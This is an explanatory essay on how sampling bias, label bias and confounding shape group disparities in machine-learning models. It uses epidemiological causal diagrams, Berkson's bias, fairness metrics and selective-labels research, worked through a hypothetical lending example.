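# Separating sampling bias from label bias when a model treats groups differently

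## Three kinds of bias in epidemiology and the usual measures of group fairness

A machine learning model can treat groups differently without good reason. For example, a face-analysis program may make more mistakes on dark-skinned women than on anyone else, or a hiring model may reject women who would have done the job well. People often blame "biased data", a term that covers several faults, and a fix for one may do nothing for another. Epidemiologists, who study the causes of disease in populations, faced the same problem decades earlier and sorted their errors into selection bias, information bias and confounding.

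A hypothetical example shows why it matters to distinguish the kinds of bias. A bank trains a model on past loans in a country with a majority and a minority language. In its records, half of the 120 majority-language borrowers repaid, but only a third of the minority-language borrowers did. The model learns this difference and approves fewer minority-language speakers.

Some repayers may be missing from the records. Suppose 120 minority speakers borrowed and 60 of them repaid, the same rate as the majority, but the branch that served 30 of the repayers never sent their files to head office. The bank then holds 90 minority files, 30 of them from people who repaid.

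Perhaps all 120 files arrived, but clerks who could not read the minority language entered 20 of the 60 repayers as defaulters. The recorded repayment rate would then be 40 out of 120, which is again a third.

The files could also be complete and correct, with region accounting for the difference. Whatever language they speak, three quarters of borrowers from the prosperous north repay, compared with a quarter of borrowers from the poor south. The majority speakers are split evenly between the two regions. Of the 120 minority speakers, only 20 come from the north and 100 come from the south, so 15 northerners and 25 southerners repay, 40 in total.

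Repayment rates by language look identical in all of these cases. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) gives two hypothetical examples that show why the source of a bias matters when trying to fix it. A medical researcher finds that her model misses heart attacks in women, so she adds more records of women who had one, and the model improves. Her colleague finds that his hiring model rates women as unsuitable and also adds more data on women, but the model does not improve. His labels are ratings by people who underrated women, so every new record has the same bias.

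### Causal diagrams

Epidemiologists use causal diagrams to distinguish such cases. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020) sets out the conventions. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second for at least one person. A missing arrow means that there is no direct effect on anyone, which is a stronger claim. The arrows never form a loop, since a variable cannot cause itself. The diagram must include every common cause of any two variables in it, even if that cause is unmeasured.

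Smoking leads people to carry lighters and also causes lung cancer (lighter ← smoking → cancer). People who carry lighters get lung cancer more often because more of them smoke, but handing out lighters would not cause cancer. The association comes from the common cause, smoking, and disappears if an investigator looks only at nonsmokers. Looking only at people with one value of a variable, or comparing people within each value, is called conditioning on that variable.

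Conditioning on the middle variable in a causal chain also removes the association that the chain creates between its two ends. If aspirin prevents heart disease only by making blood platelets clump less, then among people whose platelets clump equally, knowing who takes aspirin does not help predict who develops heart disease.

A collider is a variable with two causes, and conditioning on it can create an association between them. Suppose that a certain gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease (variant → heart disease ← smoking), and that the variant has nothing to do with whether people smoke. The two causes are then unrelated in the whole population but associated among heart patients. Patients without the variant probably fell ill for some other reason, such as smoking, so smokers are more common among them than among patients with the variant. The same happens when the investigator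 conditions on a consequence of the collider, such as use of a diuretic that doctors prescribe for heart disease.

All these cases follow one rule about paths, which are chains of arrows between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A path carries association unless a variable on it blocks it. A non-collider blocks the path when the analyst conditions on it. A collider blocks the path unless the analyst conditions on it or on anything it causes. If every path between two variables is blocked, the variables are independent. If any path is open, they are associated unless two effects cancel exactly, which is rare.

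The diagram has to come from knowledge of the subject, because the data rarely show which diagram is right. Hernán and Robins point out that a strong association between two variables is consistent with diagrams in which either causes the other, they share a hidden cause, or the investigator has unknowingly selected on a common effect. The bank's records also fit several diagrams, and someone who knows about the branch, the clerks or the regions has to choose between them.

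### Berkson's hospital patients

*Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (Berkson, 1946) gives the classic case of a collider in medical data. Two diseases that are unrelated in the population can appear related among hospital patients, because each sends people to hospital. The usual example is diabetes and gallbladder disease. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 people, a tenth have diabetes and a tenth have gallbladder disease, independently of each other. The hospital admits everyone with either disease, and a tenth of everybody else for other reasons.

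| | In the town | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 10 | 10 |
| Diabetes only | 90 | 90 |
| Gallbladder disease only | 90 | 90 |
| Neither | 810 | 81 |

In the town, 10% of diabetics have gallbladder disease, and so do 10% of people without diabetes. In the hospital, the figure for diabetics is still 10%, but for patients without diabetes it is 90 out of 171, or 53%. A doctor who saw only hospital patients might conclude that diabetes protects against gallbladder disease.

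The odds ratio puts a single number on this. It is the odds of one disease among people who have the other, divided by the odds among people who do not, and a value of 1 means no association. Here it is 1 in the town and 0.1 in the hospital. Admission multiplies each cell of the table by that cell's admission rate, so

odds ratio in the sample = odds ratio in the population × (p₁₁ × p₀₀) / (p₁₀ × p₀₁),

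where p₁₁ is the admission rate of people with both diseases, p₀₀ that of people with neither, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ those of people with just one. The distortion depends on how the rates combine, and it can go in either direction.

In real data, restricting a sample to people recently in hospital can raise or lower the odds ratio between two conditions. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, reported on household interviews with 2,784 people from the general population, 257 of whom had been in hospital in the previous six months. The odds ratio between respiratory disease and disease of the bones and organs of movement was 1.06 in the full sample and 4.06 among the recently hospitalised. It was higher in the second group because people with both conditions had been in hospital far more often (5 out of 17) than people with only one. The odds ratio between fatigue and allergic or metabolic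 disease fell from 1.89 to 0.37. The hospital figures are very imprecise because only five hospitalised people had both conditions in the first comparison, and only one did in the second.

### The structural definitions

By the early 2000s, epidemiologists had separate names for many selection problems, including volunteer bias, nonresponse bias, healthy-worker bias and loss to follow-up. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, argued that they all share one structure. Their definitions concern an exposure (the suspected cause under study) and an outcome.

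Confounding is the bias that arises when exposure and outcome share a common cause, as carrying a lighter and lung cancer do.

Selection bias is the bias that arises from conditioning on a common effect of two variables, where one is the exposure or a cause of the exposure, and the other is the outcome or a cause of the outcome. The common effect is usually inclusion in the study. Not everyone uses the term this narrowly. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that descriptive epidemiologists have traditionally applied it to errors in drawing a representative sample.

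Selection bias and confounding can be hard to tell apart, and Hernán and colleagues give an example where the difference hardly matters. Investigators study whether physical activity affects heart disease, but only among firefighters. People who like exercise are more active and more likely to become firefighters. Parental income also affects who joins, and it affects heart disease through childhood diet. Activity and heart disease have no common cause in the general population, but they become associated among firefighters because joining the service is a collider, a common effect of liking exercise and parental income. The remedy is to compare firefighters whose parents had similar incomes, as one would if parental income were a confounder.

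In other studies, the choice of method depends on the structure. Doctors treating HIV use a patient's count of CD4 immune cells to choose the next treatment, and earlier treatment has already affected that count. Adjusting for the count by comparing patients with equal counts removes the confounding for later treatment, but it introduces selection bias for the earlier treatment.

Hernán and colleagues assumed perfect measurement, so the definition of information bias has to come from elsewhere. Hernán and Robins use "information bias" and "measurement bias" for bias from errors in measuring the exposure, the outcome or anything else in the analysis. When the error puts people in the wrong category, epidemiologists call it misclassification, and the misclassification is differential when its rate depends on the group. *What Should Health Professions Students Learn About Data Bias?* (Shenson,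 Sheares and Fearce, 2025) uses the example of bathroom scales in an obesity trial. Scales that read 5% too high for every patient affect the result differently from scales that err more in one arm than in the other.

The bank's clerks misclassified differentially, losing a third of the repayers among minority speakers and none among majority speakers. Had they lost a third in both groups, the bank would have recorded 40 repayers out of 120 for each language, so it would have underestimated repayment in both groups and found no gap. Sackett cites a real instance of differential misclassification, from interviews with mothers about drugs taken in pregnancy. Among mothers whose pregnancy had ended in fetal death or malformation, 28% reported drug exposure that no earlier interview or health record could confirm, compared with 20% of mothers whose pregnancy had ended normally. The first group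 had presumably searched their memories harder.

### The same definitions for a model

The same ideas apply to machine learning, with the following notation. X stands for the features, the inputs from which the model predicts, and A is the group a person belongs to. Y is the true label, here whether the person repays, and Ỹ is the label the bank recorded. S is 1 if a person's record enters the data and 0 otherwise. The target population is the people on whom the bank will use the model.

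The bank would like to know P(Y | X), the probability of repayment given the features, in the target population. It can learn only P(Ỹ | X, S = 1), the probability of a recorded repayment given the features among people in its files. Sampling bias arises from selection into the files (S), and label bias arises from differences between Y and Ỹ. Confounding can be present even in a complete and accurate data set.

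| Name here | Name in epidemiology | Diagram for the bank | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | Selection bias | A → S ← Y | Minority repayers are half as likely as others to be in the files |
| Label bias | Information bias | A → Ỹ ← Y | A third of minority repayers appear as defaulters |
| Confounding | Confounding | A ← region → Y | Language and repayment go together only because both depend on region |

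Berkson's arithmetic applies directly to the lost files. Among all borrowers, the odds ratio between language and repayment is 1. Head office receives half the files of minority repayers and all the files of everyone else, so the odds ratio in the files it receives is 0.5. The clerks' mistakes and the regions also produce a ratio of 0.5.

The same term can mean different things in different papers, so it helps to check each author's definition. Suresh and Guttag's "measurement bias" covers badly measured features as well as labels, including proxy labels, as when a hospital tool used the cost of care as a proxy for medical need. *Dissecting Causal Biases* (Binkytė, Zhioua and Turki, 2023) applies the epidemiological scheme to fairness research, but uses "measurement bias" to mean the use of a poor proxy for a confounder, such as postcode for socio-economic status, which is a different problem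 from a wrong label.

The translation is also imperfect because epidemiologists want to estimate an effect, whereas a model only has to predict an outcome. Smoking confounds an estimate of whether lighters cause cancer, but carrying a lighter is still useful evidence for predicting cancer because smokers often carry one. Confounding therefore doesn't necessarily make a prediction wrong. If region explains the gap in repayment, the model's prediction that minority speakers in this population repay less often is still correct. The mistake is to interpret the gap as an effect of language itself, or to use the model in a country where language and region are related differently. Binkytė and colleagues define confounding bias as the observed difference between groups minus the causal effect of group membership. In the bank's case, the observed difference is 17 percentage points and the effect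 of language is zero, so all 17 points are confounding.

Selection that leaves an estimate of effect unbiased can still make a model's predictions wrong. Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023), in *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, construct an example with 10,000 patient charts in which gout and rheumatoid arthritis are unrelated. Restricting the data to the 1,427 patients of a rheumatology clinic, which both diseases lead people to visit, lowers the risk ratio from 1.0 to 0.11. Restricting it instead to a clinic that people attend only because of confirmed or suspected arthritis leaves the ratio at 1.0. An epidemiologist could use this second sample to study the effect of gout, but a model trained on it would put the probability of arthritis in a gout patient at 0.50, when the true figure is 0.01. When admission depends only on the outcome, the four selection rates cancel in the formula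 for the odds ratio, but the share of people with the outcome still changes.

The group variable A is also difficult to treat as an exposure. Hernán and Robins insist that an exposure should correspond to a reasonably well-defined intervention, and they reject "obesity" as a treatment because losing weight by dieting has a different effect on mortality from losing it by exercise. Race, sex and native language are at least as hard to define as interventions. For example, changing the language on an application form is a different intervention from changing the language a child grows up with. The diagrams still help trace where an association comes from, but "the effect of the group" needs a more careful definition than the effect of a drug.

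### Measures of the gap between groups

Most work on fairness in machine learning begins with a group metric rather than a diagram. A group metric is a number that compares a model's predictions or errors between groups. Suppose the bank's model uses only region, approving every applicant from the north and rejecting every applicant from the south. Suppose also that the regional explanation is true, and that the bank somehow learns whether each applicant would have repaid.

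| | Majority, repays | Majority, defaults | Minority, repays | Minority, defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 45 | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Rejected | 15 | 45 | 25 | 75 |

The demographic parity gap is the difference between groups in the share who receive a positive prediction, regardless of their labels. Binkytė and colleagues call it statistical disparity. The model approves 60 of 120 majority speakers (50%) and 20 of 120 minority speakers (17%), so the gap is 33 percentage points.

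The equal opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the true positive rate, the share of actual positives that the model classifies as positive. The model approves 75% of the majority speakers who would repay (45 of 60) and 37.5% of the minority speakers who would repay (15 of 40), so the gap is 37.5 percentage points.

Equalized odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, the latter being the share of actual negatives that the model wrongly approves. The false positive rates are 15 out of 60, or 25%, and 5 out of 80, or about 6%. The model meets neither requirement, since the true positive rates also differ.

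Calibration starts from the prediction instead of the outcome. A score is calibrated within groups if, in every group, the share of people with a given score who turn out positive equals that score. The model is perfectly calibrated by this definition. It gives northerners a score of 75% and southerners a score of 25%. Of the approved, 45 out of 60 majority speakers and 15 out of 20 minority speakers repay, which is 75% in each group. Of the rejected, 15 out of 60 majority speakers and 25 out of 100 minority speakers would have repaid, which is 25% in each group.

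So a single model passes one common test of fairness and fails the others by a wide margin. Better engineering would not remove the conflict, because it follows from the base rates, the share of each group whose label is positive. Write p for the base rate, TPR for the true positive rate and FPR for the false positive rate. The share of approved people who repay is

TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)).

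If both groups have a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 25%, equalized odds holds. But if the base rate is one half for majority speakers and one third for minority speakers, 75% of approved majority speakers repay, compared with only 60% of approved minority speakers. When base rates differ, equalized odds and calibration cannot both hold unless prediction is perfect. People will disagree about which to give up. Suresh and Guttag observe that loan applicants may worry most about being refused a loan they deserve, and lenders about lending to people who do not repay.

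All of these metrics except the demographic parity gap need a label, and in practice that label is Ỹ. Suppose the table above counts recorded repayments, and clerks entered 20 minority repayers as defaulters. If the model rejected all 20, it approved 15 of 60 minority repayers, and the true equal opportunity gap is 50 points. If it approved five of the 20, the true gap is about 42 points. In both cases the bank would compute a gap of 37.5 points. If sampling bias instead removes half of the minority repayers from the files, regardless of the model's decision, the true positive rate stays the same on average, but the demographic parity gap and the calibration figures shift.

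### The unbiased test set

The natural response is to compute the metrics on an unbiased test set, which is evaluation data whose sampling and labels are assumed to match the target population. A developer with such a test set could train on faulty records and still find out how the model treats people in that population.

Ordinary practice gives no such guarantee. Developers usually split one data set into a training part and a test part, so both parts lack the lost files and contain the clerks' errors. Outside benchmarks can be just as skewed. Suresh and Guttag call the problem evaluation bias and illustrate it with face analysis. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in Adience and 4.4% in IJB-A, two common benchmarks, so commercial programs could do very badly on dark-skinned women and still get good overall scores.

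Calling a test set unbiased is a judgement about what the data should look like, and metrics mean little until someone has made it. Part of that judgement is choosing the target population. Records that represent Boston may not represent Indianapolis, or Boston thirty years later. A bank, for example, has to decide whether its target population is everyone who applies for a loan, everyone who might apply, or only the people it has lent to before. The last group is the easiest to study, since the bank never sees whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

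Another part concerns the label. A recorded default may reflect a clerk's mistake or a payment that arrived a week late, so somebody must decide which records to trust and what counts as repayment.

The hardest question is whether the test set should match the world as it is. Suresh and Guttag use "historical bias" for cases where perfect sampling and measurement still lead to a harmful model, because the world the data describe is unjust. They suggest that developers might then over- or under-sample so that the data do not reflect that injustice. If the south is poor because past governments neglected it, one evaluator will keep the 40 minority repayers out of 120 as a fact about credit risk. Another will rebalance the regions until the two languages have equal base rates. Both can call their test sets unbiased, but the same model will have a different demographic parity gap on each.

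## How distorted sampling changes what a model learns

In the bank example, a branch failed to send in the files of people who had repaid. Files can go missing in other ways, and some of them leave a model's probabilities intact. The effect depends on which facts about a person influence whether that person's record enters the data. Four cases cover most of what happens in practice:

- Records of one group go missing at random.
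- Inclusion depends on recorded features, such as region.
- Inclusion depends on the outcome.
- An earlier decision determines whose outcome anyone sees. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them.

In each case the bank wants P(Y | X, A), the probability of repayment given a person's features and group. But the model learns P(Y | X, A, S = 1), the same probability among people in the files.

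### Random thinning and selection on features

Suppose a fire destroys three quarters of the minority speakers' files, whatever is in them. The survival of a file then carries no information about repayment, so

P(Y | X, A, S = 1) = P(Y | X, A).

The model's probabilities for minority speakers are still right on average, but less precise. If half of 120 borrowers repaid, the standard error of that share is about 4.6 percentage points. With 30 borrowers it is about 9.1 points, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size.

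This result assumes that the model uses group membership. A model that doesn't use it learns an average of the groups, weighted by their numbers in the data. Suppose that at a certain income half of majority speakers and 80% of minority speakers repay, and that the two groups are equally large. The model should predict 65% for everyone at that income. If only a tenth of the minority files remain in the data, it predicts about 53% and underrates minority speakers even more. Only experiments can show how much such missing files reduce accuracy on real data.

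Suppose the southern branch loses four fifths of its files, and loses repayers' and defaulters' files at the same rate. Region is one of the features in X. Among people from the same region, inclusion is again unrelated to repayment, so the equation above still holds. If region explains the whole gap, as in the third version of the bank's story, the model correctly learns that three quarters of northerners and a quarter of southerners repay.

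However, the mix of people in the files has changed. The bank now holds 40 minority files instead of 120, and half of them, rather than a third, show repayment. For the model that approves only northerners, the equal opportunity gap in these files is about 19 points, half the true gap of 37.5. So a model can learn the right probabilities from a sample even when group metrics computed from that sample are badly wrong.

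Selection on features can still damage the model itself. If selection removes every southern file, the model has to extrapolate from the northern ones. If the model fits a straight line to a curved relationship, the line will fit best where most of the files are.

### Selection on the outcome

When inclusion depends on the outcome, the learned probability changes even with unlimited data. Among people with the same features and group, the share who are positive and in the data is P(Y = 1 | X, A) × P(S = 1 | Y = 1, A). The share who are negative and in the data is P(Y = 0 | X, A) × P(S = 1 | Y = 0, A). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that the model learns:

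learned odds = true odds × P(S = 1 | Y = 1, A) / P(S = 1 | Y = 0, A).

If a sample includes people with a positive outcome at r times the rate of people in the same group with a negative outcome, a true probability p of a positive outcome becomes rp / (rp + 1 − p) in the sample. Using one r for the whole group assumes that, among members with the same outcome, inclusion does not depend on the features X. If it does, r can differ from one value of X to another.

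Suppose head office receives three out of every seven files of minority repayers and all the files of minority defaulters, so r is 3/7. An applicant with a true repayment probability of 0.7 has odds of 7/3. Multiplying by 3/7 gives odds of 1, or a probability of 0.50. A probability of 0.9 means odds of 9, which fall to 27/7, a probability of about 0.79. A probability of 1 stays at 1, because nobody with those features defaults and every file that arrives shows repayment.

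| True probability | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned probability | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 1 |

The drop is largest, at about 21 points, for people with a true probability near 0.6. Strongly predictive features therefore make the drop smaller for most people, because they leave few in the middle of the range. If the bank approves anyone above 0.5, the lost files change its decision only for applicants whose true probability is between 0.5 and 0.7.

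Suppose 48 of 80 minority applicants would repay. If the features don't help predict repayment, every applicant has a true repayment probability of 0.6, the model learns 0.39, and the bank rejects all 80. If the features separate 50 applicants with a probability of 0.9 from 30 with a probability of 0.1, the model learns 0.79 and 0.05, and the bank makes the same decisions as it would with complete files. The learned probabilities are still too low, which would matter if the bank used them to set interest rates.

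Multiplying everyone's odds by the same number also preserves the ranking within the group. A logistic regression models the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of features, so the multiplication changes only the group's constant term, by ln(3/7), or about −0.85. If the regression has no group term, part of that shift goes into the weights of features that predict the group, such as postcode.

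*Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021) uses a similar model of sampling bias, in which positive cases from the protected group go missing. Its method treats label bias as a kind of label noise, which does not directly describe missing cases. Dividing the learned odds by r, the fraction of positive cases kept, would correct them, but r cannot be determined from the surviving files.

### Selective labels

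Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, studied data in which earlier human decisions determine which outcomes are observed. For example, a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if a judge releases them. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that detention hides the outcomes that courts' risk-assessment tools are supposed to predict, namely missed court dates and new crimes.

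The problem has a longer history in medicine, where only some patients receive the definitive test for a disease. Medical statisticians call the resulting error "verification bias", and *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces research on it to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further examples from hiring, child welfare, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

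The damage from distorted sampling depends on what the decision-maker knew. Suppose a group of applicants look identical in the bank's records, but half have relatives who would help with payments. The half with such relatives repay 80% of the time and the other half 40%, so the average is 60%. If the loan officer asks applicants about relatives, lends only to those who have them and doesn't record their answers, the recorded repayment rate will be 80%. The model will then predict 80% for every applicant with the same records.

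The odds formula gives the same answer. Two thirds of the people who would repay got loans, compared with a quarter of those who would default, so r is 8/3 and the odds of repayment rise from 1.5 to 4. If the officer had used only recorded features, this would have been selection on features, and the model would have learned the right probability for the kinds of people who received loans.

*The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* (Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues, 2020) uses causal diagrams to work out what can be estimated when the data contain nothing about rejected applicants. If an algorithm made the past decisions from recorded features, an analyst with enough data can recover P(Y | X, A), the probability of outcome Y given features X and group A, but not the distribution of features among all applicants. If group membership also affects the outcome directly,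 a simple estimate of P(Y | X), which leaves out the group, is wrong too.

Human decision-makers may have information that nobody recorded. Lakkaraju and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees whether a defendant's family has come to court. P(Y | X, A) is still recoverable if such information affects the outcome only through recorded features, but if it affects the outcome directly, no amount of data is enough. Both results hold even when the human sees an algorithm's recommendation.

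The direction of the arrows also matters. In an example from Goel and colleagues, skill causes test scores rather than the other way round. Reversing that arrow can make the simple estimate wrong where it had been right.

Distorted sampling undermines group metrics more easily than predictions. Goel and colleagues deleted the people with the lowest predicted chance of a good outcome from the training data, then applied a method meant to equalise false positive rates. On census income data, the gap between groups was less than 1 percentage point in the training data and about 7 points in a complete test set. On reoffending data, it was about 0.2 points in the training data and 6 in the test set.

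In Kallus and Zhou's analysis of New York police stops, a classifier designed for equal opportunity would have wrongly targeted 14–15% of innocent Black New Yorkers, compared with 11% of innocent non-Hispanic white New Yorkers.

All of this assumes that the decision does not change the outcome. That may be reasonable for a loan, but a child welfare investigation may itself prevent harm. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats such intervention effects as a separate problem, because each person experiences only one of the possible decisions.

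### How epidemiologists classify these cases

Hernán and colleagues define selection bias structurally, as bias that comes from conditioning on a common effect. This definition leaves out the familiar problem of an unrepresentative sample. If a drug helps young people but not old people, and a trial recruits mostly the young, the trial's result can be correct for its participants but wrong for the population.

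In *Toward a Clearer Definition of Selection Bias When Estimating Causal Effects*, Lu, Cole and colleagues (2022) proposed a definition that includes both problems. Type 1 selection bias is a difference between the estimate and the true effect in the sample, caused by conditioning on a collider or a consequence of one. Type 2 is a difference between the true effect in the sample and the true effect in the target population. It arises when selection is related to an effect modifier, a variable on which the size of the effect depends, such as age in the drug trial. IARC, the World Health Organization's cancer research agency, also counts selection related to effect modifiers as selection bias.

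Kenah (2023), in *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias*, starts from what an investigator can estimate. There is no selection bias if at least one of two conditions holds, possibly after adjustment for measured variables:

- **Cohort condition:** among people with the same exposure, inclusion is independent of the outcome. The risks in the sample then match those in the population.
- **Case-control condition:** among people with the same outcome, inclusion is independent of the exposure. Odds ratios then match, but calculating risks requires outside information about the population.

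Kenah gives causal and descriptive versions of these conditions. For a model that only predicts, the relevant version is the descriptive one, with a feature in place of the exposure.

| Form of selection | Types in Lu and colleagues | Descriptive conditions in Kenah |
|---|---|---|
| Random thinning within a group | Neither, for effects within the group | Cohort condition holds |
| On recorded features | Type 2 if the features modify the effect; type 1 is possible if the analyst ignores them | Cohort condition holds given those features |
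| On the outcome | Type 1, possibly with type 2 | Within a group, only the case-control condition holds |
| Selective labels, decision based on recorded features | Same as for selection on features | Cohort condition holds given those features |
| Selective labels, decision based on hidden information about the outcome | Type 1, possibly with type 2 | In general, both fail |

Under the case-control condition, selection on the outcome preserves the odds ratios between applicants with different features, so their ranking within a group does not change. Comparisons between groups are less reliable. Inclusion in the bank's files depends on the combination of language and repayment, so neither condition holds for the association between the two.

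For a predictive model, the cohort condition is more useful because it directly tests whether the learned probabilities are right. Lu and colleagues' distinction concerns effects, and their rule for spotting type 1 bias in a diagram can miss it. *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias* (Mathur and Shpitser, 2024) gives an example in which treatment affects the outcome and the outcome affects selection. Selection is not a collider there, yet the estimate is biased even for the people in the sample. Lu and colleagues recognised this bias, but had to modify the diagram for their rule to detect it. Kenah thinks Lu and colleagues' two types probably cover almost every case in which a risk difference or risk ratio needs adjustment.

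### When biased selection reverses the model's bias

*Bias In, Bias Out* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) proved that selective labels can cause a model trained on prejudiced decisions to favor the group those decisions disfavored, rather than inherit the prejudice as people often assume.

Their main example is police officers who search pedestrians for contraband. The data show whether someone carried contraband only if an officer searched that person. Officers also notice things that predict contraband but never enter the records, such as behaviour. Finally, the officers are taste-based discriminators, which means that they judge risk accurately but demand less evidence before searching a Black pedestrian. An officer searches when

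P(Y = 1 | X, U, A) ≥ c − τA,

where U is the unrecorded information, c is the cost of a search relative to the value of finding contraband, A is 1 for Black pedestrians and 0 for white ones, and τ is the strength of the officer's bias.

Suppose three equally common kinds of Black pedestrian look the same in the records, but their chances of carrying contraband are 10%, 30% and 50%, an average of 30%. Let c be 40%.

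| Officer's bias (τ) | Risks that lead to a search | Contraband rate among people searched | Share searched | Share searched and found with contraband |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 20 points | 30%, 50% | 40% | 67% | 27% |
| 40 points | 10%, 30%, 50% | 30% | 100% | 30% |

A model trained to predict contraband from past searches learns the rate among people searched. With unbiased officers, it learns a rate of 50% for Black pedestrians, which is too high because officers searched only the most suspicious people. The more biased officers are against Black pedestrians, the lower and more favorable this estimate becomes, reaching the correct 30% with the most biased officers. The search threshold for white pedestrians never changes, so the model still gives white pedestrians with the same mix of risks a score of 50%.

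The general proof uses the same reasoning. Officers search people whose risk is above a cut-off, and the model learns the average risk of those people. More bias lowers the cut-off for Black pedestrians. The newly searched people have a lower risk than anyone the officers were already searching, so the average falls or stays the same.

In lending and hiring, prejudice raises the threshold for acceptance instead. Suppose applicants who look alike on paper have a 50%, 70% or 90% chance of repaying, in equal numbers. A loan officer with a threshold of 60% lends to the last two types, and the model learns a repayment rate of 80%. If a prejudiced officer sets a threshold of 80% for minority speakers, the model learns a rate of 90% for them. The true average is 70%, so prejudice makes the model more favourable to the minority but less accurate. By the same logic, a decision-maker who favours a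 group can produce data that make the model harsher on it.

The reversal disappears if the developer chooses a different label. The last two columns of the table show what a model would learn if it predicted the search itself, or if the developer counted everyone the police did not search as carrying nothing. Both figures rise with the officers' bias, so the model would reproduce that bias. In practice, developers of hiring software often train on past hiring decisions, and some developers of medical models count untested patients as free of the disease.

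Other changes to the assumptions matter as well:

- If officers have no unrecorded information, the model learns the correct probability at any level of bias, as long as some people with those features are searched.
- If officers plant or ignore evidence, the labels are wrong and the proof no longer applies.
- If the model does not use race, the result still holds when other features reveal race perfectly. Otherwise the gap can move in either direction.
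- Random errors in the officers' judgement leave the result intact under certain conditions. Discrimination that comes from stereotypes might not.

The theorem also compares only more biased officers with less biased ones. It does not show that the resulting model is fair.

Rambachan and Roth illustrated the result with New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They treated the officer's stated reason for a stop as unrecorded information, then deleted searches to imitate officers with different degrees of bias. As the bias grew, the top half of predicted risk included fewer Black pedestrians when the model predicted contraband among people searched, and more when it predicted either of the other labels. Because the simulated officers followed the theory's own threshold rule, this is evidence that the mechanism works with realistic features,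 but not that real officers decide this way.

A model that is more favourable to a group can be worse for the firm that uses it. *Average Profits of Prejudiced Algorithms* (Jin, 2022) compares a hiring model that predicts qualification among past hires with one that predicts the hiring decision. Predicting qualification earns the firm more until past prejudice exceeds a certain level, after which predicting the hiring decision earns more. Heavy prejudice against a group leaves only its exceptional members among past hires, so a model trained on them probably overrates the group's ordinary applicants.

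### Learning from selective labels

Several methods rely on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Contraction, which Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed, starts with the most lenient judge. Suppose she releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a stricter judge with similar cases releases 80. The analyst has the model pick the ten riskiest of the 90 defendants the lenient judge released and treats them as detained. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are all known, so the analyst can compare the model's failure rate with the stricter judge's at the same release rate. The comparison works even if the judges had unrecorded information, but it requires cases to reach judges more or less at random. It also cannot test a model that would release someone the lenient judge detained.

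*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) uses differences between decision-makers both to train models and to evaluate them. A person who has no label under one decision-maker might have received one under another. Calculating a model's exact error rate this way requires very strong assumptions.

Some people would not receive a label no matter who decided their case. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out that weighting the data cannot fix this, even when there is no hidden information, because there are no labeled examples of these people to weight. The paper suggests using the experts' decision as the label wherever experts almost always agree.

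The researchers tested this method on records from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Staff rarely rejected a call with near certainty, so the extra labels made almost no difference to overall performance. The researchers then altered the data so that staff confidently and correctly rejected many more calls. A model trained only on observed outcomes did badly on those calls, and testing it only on labelled cases did not reveal the problem. The method depends on the experts being right, but they may agree because they share a prejudice.

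*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines how much accuracy a developer must give up for fairness when some labels are missing. If the decision-maker had information that wasn't recorded, the data can only narrow the answer to a range. An exact answer requires that, among people with the same recorded features, selection is unrelated to the outcome and everyone has some chance of being selected. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026), a second model predicts the missing outcomes while the system keeps making decisions. In three partly simulated environments, this method was nearly as fair as a system with access to every outcome.

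Better records would solve part of the problem more easily. Goel and colleagues note that missing features, unlike missing labels, are avoidable. A bank that kept the applications it rejected would know how features are distributed among all its applicants. It could then calculate its demographic parity gap correctly, although it still would not know which rejected applicants would have repaid.

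## How distorted labels change what a model learns

A bank that has every borrower's file can still train a bad model if some files show the wrong outcome, for example because clerks marked repaid loans to minority borrowers as defaults. Such errors affect a model differently from missing files, and clerks are only one source of them.

Sometimes a developer cannot observe the outcome they want to predict and uses another in its place, such as the cost of a patient's care instead of how ill the patient is. Even if every cost is recorded accurately, treating cost as a measure of illness introduces error.

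Other labels are human judgements, and the people who make them may hold groups to different standards. In Suresh and Guttag's hiring example, the labels came from supervisors who underrated women.

Labels can also go wrong when one group is monitored more closely than another. Police record an offence only if they find out about it, so two groups that offend equally often will have different records if police patrol one group's streets more. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, cite two studies that checked police records against independent measurements. In Seattle, police concentrated on certain areas and were more likely to arrest a Black person who delivered drugs than a white person who did the same. The other study estimated speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the same amount of speeding led to different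 numbers of tickets in different neighbourhoods.

Undetected offences make labels wrong if the developer records "innocent" for everyone the police did not catch. If the developer leaves those people's labels blank, the problem is selective labels instead.

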